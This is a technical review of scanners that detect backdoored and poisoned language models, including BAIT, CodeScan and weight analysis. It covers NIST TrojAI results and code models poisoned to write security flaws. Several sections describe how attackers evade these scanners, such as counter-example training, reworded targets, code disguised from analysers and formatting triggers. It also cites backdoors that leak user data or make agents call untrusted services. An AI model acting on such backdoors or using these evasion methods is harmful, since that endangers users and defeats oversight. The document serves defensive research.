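The pretrain round used versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA as their training methods. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

The test team trained 209 candidate models with varied settings, such as a poison rate of 1% or 2% and between one and 16 passes through the training data. A backdoored model qualified only if each of its triggers had an attack success rate above 95%, which excluded weakly learned backdoors from the competition. The model also had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 0.25.

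Some triggers were common idioms and others were meaningless combinations of words. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When a prompt ended in "mercury", the backdoored model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", because the phrase had appeared many times during poisoning and rarely before. Once the model began one of the attacker's responses, it continued just as predictably.

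BAIT relies on this predictability in targets. The models in these tests had probably memorised the triggers too, because they learned to predict running text that contained them. A scanner that looked for suspiciously fixed sequences could therefore succeed by finding either the trigger or the target.

For the instruct round, the test team made the target harder to predict by using a Llama model to write altered answers to questions from a public dataset. In one example, the triggered model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a related fictional product. It also invented advertisements that were not in its training data, so a scanner had no single sentence to reconstruct.

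The detectors submitted for this round had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. Their cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was above 1.0, worse than the 0.69 of a detector that always assigned a probability of 50%.

In a third round, teams had to remove backdoors instead of finding them. In one snapshot of the round's leaderboard, the top entry still left an average attack success rate of 66%.

### What BAIT's perfect score is worth

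The 12 TrojAI models among the 153 in BAIT's results are almost certainly the released ones, since the teams never received the hidden ones. Shen and colleagues separately report that BAIT placed first on the leaderboard in round 19, their name for the pretrain round, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), which tests another detector on this round, reports that the hidden set contains six clean and six backdoored models.

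A random ordering would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six backdoored models above all six clean ones, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But 12 models are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. Even if BAIT's usual threshold had caught all six backdoored models, the true rate could be as low as 61%, by the calculation used for the 153 models.

NIST ran the round in two versions, and the best evidence for BAIT is its result on the second. In the report by Reese and colleagues, BAIT's developers say that they wrote the scanner for the first version and that it scored 1.00 on the second at its first attempt, without tuning. They therefore can't have adjusted it to the second hidden set by watching the score. No other team submitted to the second version until weeks later. However, BAIT's developers don't say exactly how the two versions differed, so it's hard to know how much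 BAIT had to generalise.

They also write that BAIT won "the two LLM rounds". They probably mean these two versions, because they give no result for the instruct round. If they do mean the instruct round, BAIT won it with a ROC-AUC below 0.6.

The pretrain round can't show that BAIT is better than its rivals, because several teams had perfect scores. One was SRI International, whose method looks for text that a model has memorised. It splits a sequence into an opening $x$ and a continuation $y$, and measures how much the opening raises the probability of the continuation:

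$$\log \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)} = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

Suppose a continuation has a probability of 0.99 after its opening. The logarithm is 13.8 if the continuation's normal probability is one in a million, but only 2.3 if it is 10%. BAIT's Q-score would be high in both cases, because it doesn't account for how common the continuation is elsewhere. SRI's comparison should help discount phrases the model often produces anyway. The full score also multiplies the logarithm by $P(x,y)$, which gives more weight to sequences the model is likely to generate.

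SRI's detector had a slightly better cross-entropy than BAIT, at 0.28 against 0.32. The difference may come from how the teams converted their scores into probabilities, so it is weak evidence of which method finds more backdoors.

### Looking at the weights instead

Weight analysis, the main rival approach in TrojAI, looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model. The detector calculates summary statistics for each layer's weights, such as their mean, range and singular values. A classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored then uses these statistics to predict whether a new model has a backdoor.

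This can be very fast. In a question-answering round from August 2023, one version took 2,974 seconds to check all the models and had a ROC-AUC of 0.95. If that covered the 240 test models, it spent about 12 seconds on each. BAIT takes an average of 13 minutes per model, though the models it scans are much larger.

Weight analysis is limited because the new model has to resemble the known ones. In an object-detection round with two architectures and one dataset, a simple linear classifier had a ROC-AUC of up to 0.96. In a later round with a wider range of architectures and datasets, its variants scored between 0.51 and 0.56, and a method with more elaborate statistics scored 0.75. ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion method, scored 0.93 in the same round.

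The two main sets of weight-analysis results in Reese and colleagues include no round on large language models. The approach should suit these models in one respect, because they were all fine-tuned from an existing model, so a detector can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. But a dozen released examples are very few for learning which of 7 billion weights matter. In tests that kept the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection also got worse as models grew, probably because a larger model can spread a backdoor over more small changes.

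Weight analysis gives no direct evidence of a backdoor, such as the trigger itself. One team therefore proposed using it to screen many models quickly, then using inversion to check the suspicious ones.

### Backdoors that work only sometimes

An attack success rate below 95% can be enough for an attacker. If a backdoor works on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten tries give an 89% chance of at least one success. A backdoor like this might also need fewer poisoned examples.

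Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tested how well TrojAI's detectors find weak backdoors. They used models that NIST had trained but left out of the competition, starting with the question-answering round from August 2023. A backdoored model qualified for that round only if its F1 score on triggered questions, the measure of attack success, was above 0.75. Most of the weak models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The detectors worked almost as well on these models as on those in the competition, and the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

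The result was different for the pretrain round. Among 40 models, the researchers found 12 that passed the MMLU requirement but had an attack success rate below 95% for every trigger. They ran the best detector from each team on these models. Four detectors had scored 1.00 on the official test set, but their results on the weak backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Reese and colleagues number the four detectors instead of naming them, so it isn't clear how BAIT did.

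Under BAIT's theory, the scanner could still flag a model that gives each target token a probability slightly below 1, but it would probably miss one whose backdoor works perfectly on half of the triggered prompts and never on the others.

Besides weakness, the target's position in the poisoned training text may also help explain the worse results. NIST put the target directly after the trigger in some cases and at a random later point in others. In a separate experiment on 40 models from this round, researchers trained simple classifiers (linear probes) to recognise from a model's internal activity when its backdoor was active. The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the target directly followed the trigger and 0.865 when it came later.

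Across all the backdoors, the probes' accuracy rose with the attack success rate (correlation 0.82). Within the two groups, the correlations were only 0.48 and −0.20, so the position of the target explained much of the pattern. The weak backdoors in the detector test may have been mostly those with randomly placed targets. If so, part of the drop came from how NIST inserted the target rather than from how rarely the backdoor worked. Testing this would require comparing weak and strong backdoors whose targets were placed in the same way.

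### Backdoors that nobody planted

Ordinary training can also leave a model with inputs that push it towards a wrong output. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. A model that has always seen cows on grass, for instance, may treat grass as a sign of a cow. A scanner that searches for such inputs can mistake a natural trojan for an attack.

The clearest figures come from image models. ODSCAN's developers note that a search can find patches that fool a clean object detector more than 50% of the time. The triggers their method recovers from backdoored models often work only 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rate alone can't distinguish clean models from backdoored ones.

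Another method, Ex-Ray, checks whether a recovered trigger merely reproduces a normal difference between two classes. Suppose two people, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses. A patch that makes the model classify Alex as Brian is a natural trigger if it merely reproduces Brian's nose. Adding this check raised the accuracy of three existing scanners, by 17% to 41% for the first, 25% for the second, and 2% to 15% for the third. Natural triggers must therefore have caused many of the earlier errors.

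In another experiment, the test team studied a clean model that sorts places into categories. They grouped its images by properties such as hour of the day, cloud cover and map zone, and compared the model's performance inside and outside each group. For military facilities, the difference in performance between images taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and all the others had a z-score of −14.3, meaning it was more than 14 standard deviations from zero. For one range of map zones, the z-score was −15.5.

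The team tried 288 time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates the result, but a value this large would still almost never occur by chance. The experiment shows that irrelevant features can strongly affect a clean model's accuracy, but not that they force one particular answer, as a planted trigger does. The team left for future work whether models with more of these weaknesses cause more false alarms.

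There is much less evidence for language models. The TrojAI study of natural trojans in these models examined planted backdoors instead, in one Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and two Gemma 2 models with 9 billion each. It measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it processes the next. On five prompts for each trigger, the Gemma models gave more attention to their own trigger than a clean model did. This result might help researchers recognise natural trojans, but it does not show how common they are.

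For BAIT, the equivalent of a natural trojan would be a stock phrase, and one may have caused its false alarm on a clean Mistral model. False alarms could be more common outside TrojAI. The test team tried to make its models accurate and resistant to adversarial inputs, which removes some natural weaknesses, and models in a public repository may not have been trained as carefully.

### Is trigger inversion a success or obsolete?

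Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitive rounds", especially as models grew. They also write that the range of possible inputs to large language models, together with subtler attacks, makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible", which seems to conflict with their assessment of trigger inversion.

The first conclusion is based mainly on older kinds of models. In 11 rounds on image classifiers, object detectors and smaller text models, the trigger-inversion entries from Purdue University, where BAIT also originated, had ROC-AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96. The pretrain round is the only one in the same list of results that tested large language models. BAIT and SRI's detector appear there under trigger inversion, although neither searches for a trigger in the usual way. The report defines trigger inversion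 as reconstructing the trigger using gradients, but BAIT doesn't reconstruct the trigger or use gradients.

The second conclusion fits the instruct round, where detectors performed close to chance, and the trigger searches that BAIT's developers tried on chatbots with little success. But it is too broad for backdoors with a fixed target. Several teams ranked the hidden models in the pretrain round perfectly, and BAIT can scan a model of that size in minutes.

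The two conclusions are therefore compatible if the first applies to models with a limited set of outputs and the second to chatbots with open-ended outputs. BAIT's success is an exception to the second conclusion, and was possible because the targets always use the same words.

The subtler attacks that worry Reese and colleagues also include triggers based on an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which would be much harder to search for. They might be less of a problem for BAIT, which doesn't search for the trigger, as long as the target stayed fixed. TrojAI's detection rounds didn't test this, because their text triggers were always specific words or phrases.

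## CodeScan: scanning models that write code

Many developers use language models to complete their code. An attacker can poison such a model so that it writes code with a security flaw, which the developer may then ship. The attacker's target is the flaw, which the model can write with many different file names, variable names and surrounding lines, but BAIT was built for targets that always use the same words.

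Yan and colleagues give an example from Flask, a Python framework for building websites. To display a page, a clean model suggests `render_template()`, which makes visitors' input safe before showing it. The poisoned model suggests `jinja2.Template(f.read()).render()`, which displays the page without that protection. A malicious visitor can then run scripts in other people's browsers, a weakness called cross-site scripting. Both versions display the page, so the developer may not notice the difference.

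CodeScan, described in a paper for the ACM CCS 2026 security conference, compares the structure of the code a model writes instead of its exact tokens, then uses a second language model to judge whether that code is unsafe. In its developers' tests, CodeScan recovered the right flaw from 81 of 84 poisoned code models and raised a false alarm on 2 of 27 clean ones. BAIT recovered the right flaw from 8 of the same poisoned models and raised 19 false alarms.

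### Why BAIT fails on code

BAIT assumes that only an attacker's target continues the same way after unrelated prompts. This assumption fails for code, which is far more repetitive than other text. For instance, if the scanner adds the word `month` to a program, even a clean model lists January, February, March and the rest, whatever the program is about. Each token has a probability near 1, so this harmless list gets a very high Q-score, which is BAIT's average probability for the tokens of a recovered sequence.

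Classifiers that label code have a similar problem with natural trojans. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) traces them to ordinary variable or function names that happened to occur mostly with one label in the training data.

BAIT also misses real targets. One version of the Flask flaw starts with `with open("index.html") as f:` and has the unsafe `jinja2` call on the next line. After `with`, a poisoned model reliably writes this pattern, but the file name varies by prompt among `index.html`, `order.html` and `unsubscribe.html`. If these three names are equally likely, the entropy of the averaged probabilities is $\ln 3 = 1.10$. BAIT's default limit is 1.0, so it would abandon `with` before reaching the unsafe line.

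Even when BAIT gets past the file name, the code after the flaw can lower the score. BAIT stops where the model ends its answer, so it also includes this later code, which differs from prompt to prompt.

As a result, no Q-score threshold separates correct results from wrong ones. On one CodeLlama model, BAIT recovered a complete flaw with a Q-score of only 0.719. On a Qwen model, it recovered a harmless browser identification string, starting with "Mozilla/5.0", with a score of 0.899. Most of the correct results with high scores came from a single attack with unusually long targets, which the models had probably memorised more firmly.

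### How CodeScan finds a common structure

The defender first has to name a vulnerability to look for and collect 20 clean prompts for it. Each prompt is an ordinary piece of code, cut off just before the line where a programmer would have to choose between a safe and an unsafe method. CodeScan then works through the vocabulary:

1. Take one token, add it to each of the 20 prompts, and let the model write up to 60 more tokens.
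2. Remove comments and blank lines from the 20 completions and split them into lines.
3. Parse the first line of each completion into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical parts, and replace names and constants with placeholders.
4. Put completions with the same tree into one cluster, and check whether one or two clusters dominate.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the next line for the completions in those clusters. When a group no longer agrees, keep the lines it shared as a candidate.
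6. Rebuild a typical piece of code from each candidate, and ask a language model (GPT-5 mini in the main tests) whether it contains the named vulnerability.
7. If it does, flag the model. Otherwise, go on to the next token.

With placeholders, `with open("index.html") as f:` and `with open("order.html") as page:` are the same line, so the file name no longer ends the search.

The check in step 4 depends on the sizes of the clusters. If the largest has more than five completions and is at least twice the size of the next, CodeScan keeps only that one. If not, it calculates the entropy of the sizes. For $K$ clusters with shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$,

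$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad H_{\max} = \log_2 K$$

CodeScan keeps the two largest clusters if $H$ is at most 85% of the maximum, and otherwise stops extending the group. It follows no more than two branches at once. These four splits of 20 completions show how the rule works:

| Cluster sizes | Largest ÷ second largest | $H / H_{\max}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4, 2 | 3.5 | not needed | Keep the cluster of 14 |
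| 9, 8, 1, 1, 1 | 1.1 | 0.73 | Keep the clusters of 9 and 8 |
| 8, 6, 6 | 1.3 | 0.99 | Stop |
| 13, 7 | 1.9 | 0.93 | Stop |

The last row is a little odd, since 13 of the 20 completions agree. But stopping loses less here than in BAIT, because CodeScan still forwards the lines the group shared up to that point.

Placeholders also hide details that determine whether code is safe. Python programs often fetch web pages with `requests.get(url)`, which checks the server's security certificate unless the call includes `verify=False`. A cluster may contain calls with and without this argument, so in step 6 CodeScan takes a majority vote on each part of the code. The rebuilt code includes the argument if most completions do.

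Unlike BAIT, CodeScan needs only the text that a model writes, so it could scan services that don't reveal token probabilities. The service must let the user supply the start of the completion, which code-completion tools already do.

CodeScan also doesn't need the model's own vocabulary. Yan and colleagues scanned three poisoned models with the vocabularies of three model families and detected the attack every time. However, a full pass over a 32,000-token vocabulary requires 640,000 completions, or up to 38 million tokens of text.

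### How Yan and colleagues tested it

The test covered 117 models. Of these, 84 were poisoned versions of three models with about 7 billion parameters each (CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2), and 27 were clean. The other six were poisoned models with 14 to 34 billion parameters. Poison rates ranged from 1% to 5%.

Each of the 84 models had one of three flaws from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses:

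- cross-site scripting through direct use of `jinja2` (30 models)
- switching off certificate checks (30 models)
- accepting connections on every network interface, which can expose a program to outsiders (24 models)

Yan and colleagues planted the flaws with four published attacks. Simple puts the unsafe code into the training data openly, and Covert hides it in comments. TrojanPuzzle leaves out a word of the unsafe code and teaches the model to copy it from the prompt. CodeBreaker, introduced in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses GPT-4 to rewrite the unsafe code so that security tools don't detect it. One version is meant to evade conventional tools and the other GPT-4 itself. Half of the models had a trigger, and the rest had learned to write the flaw in ordinary programs without one.

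The simplest experiment gave both scanners the target's true first token. CodeScan recovered 82 of the 84 targets and BAIT recovered 36. BAIT stopped early on 24 models and produced the wrong code on another 24. On the network flaw, BAIT often recovered the first line, but the model then wrote the rest of the unsafe code as comments, perhaps because it had learned to treat such code with caution.

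Both of CodeScan's failures involved TrojanPuzzle. The word `render` was part of the trigger, and the model had learned to copy it into the unsafe line. Without the trigger, the model wrote `jinja2.Template(f.read()).()`, which isn't valid Python. A CodeLlama model backdoored with the same attack filled in the missing word by itself, so CodeScan recovered that target.

### Results of the full scans

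In the full scans, neither scanner was given the first token, and each had six hours per model. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Yan and colleagues report.

| Flaw | Poisoned models | BAIT: flagged | BAIT: right target | CodeScan: flagged | CodeScan: right target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 30 | 30 | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Certificate checks | 30 | 29 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
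| Network interfaces | 24 | 6 | 3 | 24 | 23 |
| Total | 84 | 65 | 8 | 84 | 81 |

For cross-site scripting, recall alone is misleading, because BAIT's reported recall is 1.0 although it found only 4 of the 30 targets. Yan and colleagues count a poisoned model as correctly detected only if the scanner both flags it and recovers the right flaw. If the scanner flags the model but recovers something else, they count a false positive, not a miss. BAIT flagged all 30 models, so it had no misses, and its recall was $4/(4+0) = 1.0$. Its precision was $4/(4+26) = 0.13$.

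The stricter count makes sense because a wrong target often means the scanner flagged the model for the wrong reason. Results on clean models confirm this. BAIT flagged 77% of the poisoned models and 70.4% of the clean ones, so its verdict was almost no help in telling whether a model was poisoned. CodeScan flagged every poisoned model and 7.4% of the clean ones.

CodeScan also recovered text much closer to the true target than BAIT did. Its average BLEU scores for the nine combinations of flaw and model family ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, compared with 0.01 to 0.46 for BAIT.

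CodeScan was also faster than BAIT. It took an average of 28 to 90 minutes to scan a poisoned model, depending on the flaw, while BAIT took 3.5 to 5.8 hours. CodeScan's time varied widely because it stops as soon as it finds the flaw. It averaged 18 seconds for one group of StarCoder models and about four hours for one group of CodeLlama models. To judge a model clean, it must go through the whole vocabulary or reach the six-hour limit.

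### How fair is the comparison?

Yan and colleagues had to choose BAIT's settings themselves. They lowered its threshold from 0.9 to 0.85 after looking at the Q-scores of right and wrong answers on poisoned code models. Lowering the threshold can add false alarms but not remove them, so BAIT might have flagged fewer clean models at 0.9. They also let it recover 60 tokens instead of 20. Some targets are longer than 20 tokens, but when the target is short, the extra length leaves more room for unrelated code to lower its score.

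They also ended each BAIT scan at the first sequence that scored above 0.9, so BAIT may have stopped at a harmless idiom before it reached the real target. This doesn't affect the results on clean models, where one such sequence causes a false alarm whether or not the scan continues.

In other respects they helped BAIT. If a scan of a poisoned model ran out of time before reaching the target's true first token, they tried that token for BAIT, which no real defender could do. They did not do this for CodeScan. The time limit also spared BAIT any false alarms it would have raised later. Different settings might have improved BAIT's results, but probably not enough to match CodeScan's, since BAIT failed on more than half of the models even with the right first token.

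A more basic advantage of CodeScan is that the defender tells it what to look for. Yan and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving BAIT the same analyser, a language model. BAIT then found the right target in 18 of the 84 models, compared with 8 on its own, so most of its failures happen before the recovered code is judged.

Without CodeScan's structural comparison, the analyser found 77 targets. Most of CodeScan's lead over BAIT therefore seems to come from asking a capable model about a named flaw, since the structural comparison adds only four targets. The comparison should also help prevent false alarms, because any model may occasionally write unsafe code, and such accidents rarely share a structure across many prompts.

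This works only if the analyser is good. Yan and colleagues tested several analysers on 300 pieces of vulnerable code, which GPT-4 had disguised with CodeBreaker's methods. When told which flaw to look for, GPT-4 found 23% of the flaws in the half disguised to evade GPT-4, and GPT-5 mini found 98%. But all 300 samples were vulnerable, so an analyser that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The evidence that GPT-5 mini can also recognise safe code comes from the scans, where it made a few mistakes. In one, it mistook the meaningless expression `INADDR - ANY - N - N` for a real network setting.

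Some of CodeScan's developers also worked on CodeBreaker, and the training data and prompts for the test came from that project. Tests by another group on other data would show how much the results depend on this overlap.

### Poisoning without a trigger

Half of the 84 models had no backdoor in the strict sense, because they write unsafe code whenever a program calls for the kind of line the flaw affects, with no trigger needed. Trigger inversion therefore has no trigger to search for in them. The same is true of Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested on insecure code, but with a trigger.

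Checking the training data, when it is available, doesn't solve the problem either. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studied an attack that leaves the description of a programming task unchanged but replaces the safe solution with an unsafe one that does the same job. It tested three ways of finding the poisoned examples. Two look for examples that stand out in the model's internal activity. These had worked moderately well in earlier studies, where each poisoned example contained a trigger, but here they failed to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. The third, Semgrep, which searches code for known unsafe patterns, missed some poisoned examples and flagged some clean ones.

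Target inversion doesn't depend on a trigger, so CodeScan can scan models with and without one in the same way. It found the right target in 41 of the 42 models without a trigger and 40 of the 42 with one. Scanning was also faster for the models without a trigger, averaging about 28 minutes compared with 88. A likely reason is that many tokens can lead such a model to the unsafe code, so CodeScan often finds that code before reaching the target's actual first token.

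A defender could also run the 20 prompts as they are and read what the model writes. This should work for a strong attack, but a weakly poisoned model may rarely produce the flaw this way. Adding the first token makes the flaw more likely to appear.

### Trying to evade CodeScan

An attacker might look for a poison rate high enough for the attack to work but too low for CodeScan to recover the target. Yan and colleagues tested this on CodeLlama with the cross-site scripting flaw, poisoning from about 0.2% to 5% of 80,000 training examples. CodeScan recovered the target even at rates where the attack seldom succeeded, and they found no rate at which the attack worked reliably and went undetected. They gave CodeScan the true first token, so a full scan might do somewhat worse, and they tested only one model family.

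An attacker could also write the same flaw in several ways. Yan and colleagues trained one model on three versions with the same trigger. CodeScan found two of the three, which is enough to flag the model. The attack also became less effective. With five attempts per prompt, the most successful version appeared for 8 of 20 prompts, and each of the others for 2.

A better disguise might be more effective. Yan and colleagues repeated CodeBreaker's method with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4 and obtained six lines of unsafe code that, by their account, evade GPT-5 models. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol identified what the code did but reported no vulnerability. It is debatable whether the code evaded GPT-5 mini, which reported "server-side template injection". GPT-5 had reported the same vulnerability in the undisguised code, but Yan and colleagues count GPT-5 mini's answer as the wrong vulnerability.

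They then planted the disguised code in a CodeLlama model. CodeScan recovered the code when given the right first token, but they confirmed this by reading the output themselves because they didn't trust the analyser to do it. The structural search evidently works despite the disguise, but an automatic scan would pass the model as clean if the analyser failed to recognise the flaw.

CodeScan held up well in several smaller tests:

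- It detected all six of the larger models. There were no clean models of that size, so this test says nothing about false alarms.
- It detected two additional types of flaw in all three model families, with one model for each combination.
- It found all three of the main flaws in a single model, though the last took 19,593 seconds, about half an hour short of the six-hour limit.
- It worked with a downloadable analyser, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at roughly three times the running cost.
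- It detected a backdoor that BadEdit had written directly into the weights of a CodeLlama model.

The search did get much worse when the model could write only 20 tokens per prompt, because the unsafe code often didn't fit.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Clean models also write unsafe code. Dark Reading's *Researchers Turn Code Completion LLMs Into Attack Tools* points out that public code is full of vulnerabilities, so models trained on it are in a sense already poisoned. This complicated the scans for the network flaw, because even clean models often wrote `s.bind("", 0)`, which accepts connections on every interface and is common in tutorials. Yan and colleagues therefore told the analyser to ignore that call.

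This exception lowers the false positive rate, but a defender scanning for a new flaw would first have to discover similar exceptions. It also gives attackers a loophole, because CodeScan would miss a poisoned model whose target was exactly that line. These problems arise because CodeScan detects a model's tendency to write unsafe code but can't determine whether anyone intended it. That may not matter much to a developer choosing a model, since the code is unsafe either way. It matters more to someone checking whether a supplier has tampered with a model.

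Each scan covers only one named flaw, so false alarms also add up across scans. The observed rate of two in 27 (7.4%) is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. Even at 7.4%, a clean model scanned for five flaws would have a 32% chance of at least one false alarm if the scans were independent, rising to 68% for 15 flaws. Those 15 scans could take up to 90 hours. CodeScan is therefore practical for checking a short list of serious flaws, but not for a general search.

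CodeScan misses any flaw that isn't on the list, and the method may not suit some flaws at all. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the formatting of the developer's own code as the trigger, such as the layout produced by the code formatter Black, so the developer sets off the attack by working as usual. The poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B model wrote code with missing or faulty input checks in up to 95% of cases when the formatting matched.

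The training examples covered five types of flaw in 220 uses, from healthcare to finance, so the unsafe code has no single structure for CodeScan to recover. A missing check is especially hard to recover because it has no first token to try. Yan and colleagues didn't test CodeScan on this attack. A defender might do better to exploit the trigger, which is a formatting style, since only a few styles are in wide use. The defender could quickly reformat the clean prompts in each of these styles and inspect the completions, but this would miss an attack that used a less common style.

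## Backdoors whose output is not a fixed text

CodeScan can cope with changing file names because the unsafe code keeps the same structure. The output of many chatbot backdoors has no such fixed structure. A triggered model may answer a dangerous question, pass on a user's private data or criticise a politician, using different words each time.

BAIT can recover a target under three conditions:

- **The target is nearly the same text each time.** BAIT looks for one sequence of tokens, so it needs a sequence that the model learned repeatedly.
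- **The target doesn't depend on the prompt.** BAIT averages its probabilities over 20 unrelated prompts, and words that suit only one of them get a low average.
- **The model learned the target strongly.** Each target token must make the next one very likely even when the trigger is absent.

A target can meet one of the first two conditions without the other. The random gibberish that Souly and colleagues trained some models to produce doesn't depend on the prompt, but it is different every time. A paraphrased slogan also varies randomly, but it has a limited number of versions, and BAIT may find one of them.

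### Which targets meet the conditions

The table sorts common targets by the first two conditions. The third depends on how the attacker trained the model.

| Target | Same text each time? | Independent of the prompt? | What BAIT could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan, link or command | Yes | Yes | The whole target |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Nearly | Mostly | A refusal that may look innocent |
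| Paraphrased message | One of several versions | Yes | One version |
| Leak of the user's data | Only the text around the data | No | The fixed text at most |
| Removal of refusals | No | No | Probably nothing |
| Change of tone or policy | No | No | A recurring phrase at most |

BAIT's main tests cover only the first row, but newer work on backdoor defences tests a wider range of backdoors. *LoRAScan* (2026) separately tests backdoors that remove refusals, cause refusals and add negative phrases to answers. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) includes both kinds of refusal backdoor and a fixed biased response. It found backdoors that cause refusals harder to suppress than the others, probably because they reuse the model's legitimate safety mechanisms. This overlap is also a problem for BAIT, because a clean chatbot may complete "Sorry,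 I cannot" as confidently as a backdoored one.

A backdoor that leaks data can have output that is only partly fixed. In an example from *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), an assistant has collected personal details about a video streamer over many chats. When triggered, it sends them to the attacker's server. The details differ for every user, but if the server's address stays the same, BAIT might recover the address.

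*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reveal their system prompt after the fixed opening "Here is the system prompt:". These models also revealed system prompts that were not in their training data, including random strings, so they had learned to copy whatever system prompt they were given. BAIT would have to start from "Here", which also begins many ordinary answers.

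A defender could make such a leak easier to find by using the same system prompt in all 20 test prompts, so that the leaked text no longer varies. But a clean model might also copy its system prompt after that opening, so the defender would need a clean model for comparison.

Backdoors that change the tone of a model's answers give BAIT the least fixed text to reconstruct. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack called virtual prompt injection. Whenever a conversation turns to a certain politician, for instance, the model behaves as if the user had also asked for a negative description. The answers are all negative but may have no sentence in common. The altered answers in TrojAI's instruct round were similar, and detectors in that round did little better than guessing.

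The same survey describes a backdoor in AI agents that changes only the intermediate steps. The agent might call an untrusted service and still give the user the right answer. The call could be a fixed text, but a scanner that checks only final answers would miss it.

### Weakening the links between target tokens

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to break the links between target tokens. For every poisoned example, they added a counter-example without the trigger, in which four random tokens from the target appear at random places in a normal answer. In one, a haiku about summer starts with "Click", the first word of the malicious-link target. The model should learn from this that "Click" can be followed by ordinary text.

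They trained LLaMA2-7B models on Alpaca with different amounts of this data. They measured the attack's strength as the average BLEU score of the model's answers against the target when the trigger is present, and the model's usefulness as the average BLEU score of its answers against the dataset's reference answers when the trigger is absent.

| Poisoned examples + counter-examples | Attack strength | Usefulness | Prompts that produce the target without the trigger | Q-score |
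|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11.2% | 0% | 0.35 |
| 1% + 1% | 4.7% | 11.1% | 1% | 0.43 |
| 10% + 10% | 83% | 8.8% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 15% + 15% | 82% | 8.2% | 8% | 0.92 |
| 20% + 20% | 91% | 7.6% | 9% | 0.89 |
| 25% + 25% | 97% | 6.9% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 30% + 30% | 100% | 6.4% | 10% | 0.76 |

The attack evaded detection at the 0.9 threshold only when the attacker altered 40% of the training data. At that rate, the model's usefulness fell to about two thirds of its original value. At the lowest rate, the backdoor hardly worked.

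The model that evaded the scan was also easy to detect by other means. It produced the target on 9% of ordinary prompts, so someone who read its answers to 20 of them would have an 85% chance of seeing the target at least once, if the prompts were independent.

It's harder to judge how much the counter-examples damaged the model. Even the clean model scored only 11.2%, because an open-ended question has many good answers that share few words with the reference. Shen and colleagues also didn't train models at the same poison rates without counter-examples, so some of the damage may come from the poisoning itself.

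*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) lists this kind of training as a way to bypass BAIT. The experiment suggests that the bypass takes a lot of data, but the 40% figure comes from one crude attack and is not the minimum. BAIT puts the target's first token at the start of the answer, which random insertion rarely does. Counter-examples aimed more precisely at BAIT's test might therefore achieve more with less data.

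The three models that the scan missed still had Q-scores more than twice the clean model's. A threshold of 0.7 would have caught all five working backdoors in this experiment, but lowering the threshold could cause more false alarms elsewhere.

### Rewording the target

An attacker can also teach the model many versions of the same message. Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite "Micheal! He is the best!" in up to 20 ways and assigned a random version to each poisoned example. They counted the attack as successful if the answer named Micheal and praised him.

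| Poison rate | Versions | Attack success rate | Q-score | BAIT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 | Missed |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 | Missed |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 | Caught |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 | Caught |

BAIT detected both strongly poisoned models and missed both with weaker poisoning. Each version appeared in 1% of the training examples for both the first and last models, but the last had a much higher Q-score. The total amount of poisoning may therefore matter more than the amount per version, perhaps because the versions share many words. This interpretation is tentative because there was only one model for each setting.

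Shen and colleagues consider the two misses less serious because those attacks are less harmful. A backdoor that works half the time does reach half as many people as one that always works, but if 1,000 voters trigger the first backdoor, about 540 still get a recommendation for Micheal.

A low success rate matters even less to an attacker who can send prompts directly, because they can keep trying, as with TrojAI's weak backdoors. At a 49% success rate, four independent attempts have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. If the target were a command to delete a database, one success would be enough. But Shen and colleagues measured these rates only for the slogan, and the rates for a command might differ.

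The weaker attacks are easier to notice. In over 80% of the failures that Shen and colleagues examined, the model praised someone without naming Micheal. If that share holds for both models, more than a third of triggered prompts would get an odd reply such as "He is the best!" This might alert a user, but the backdoor is still not harmless, and a scanner that misses it has failed.

BAIT's recovered text could help here. For the model with a Q-score of only 0.528, BAIT returned "Micheal is the best!", which anyone reading it would find suspicious. The score alone would not have been enough to flag the model, because clean models can have similar scores. Reading the best sequence from every model, including those below the threshold, is feasible for a few dozen models but not for a whole repository.

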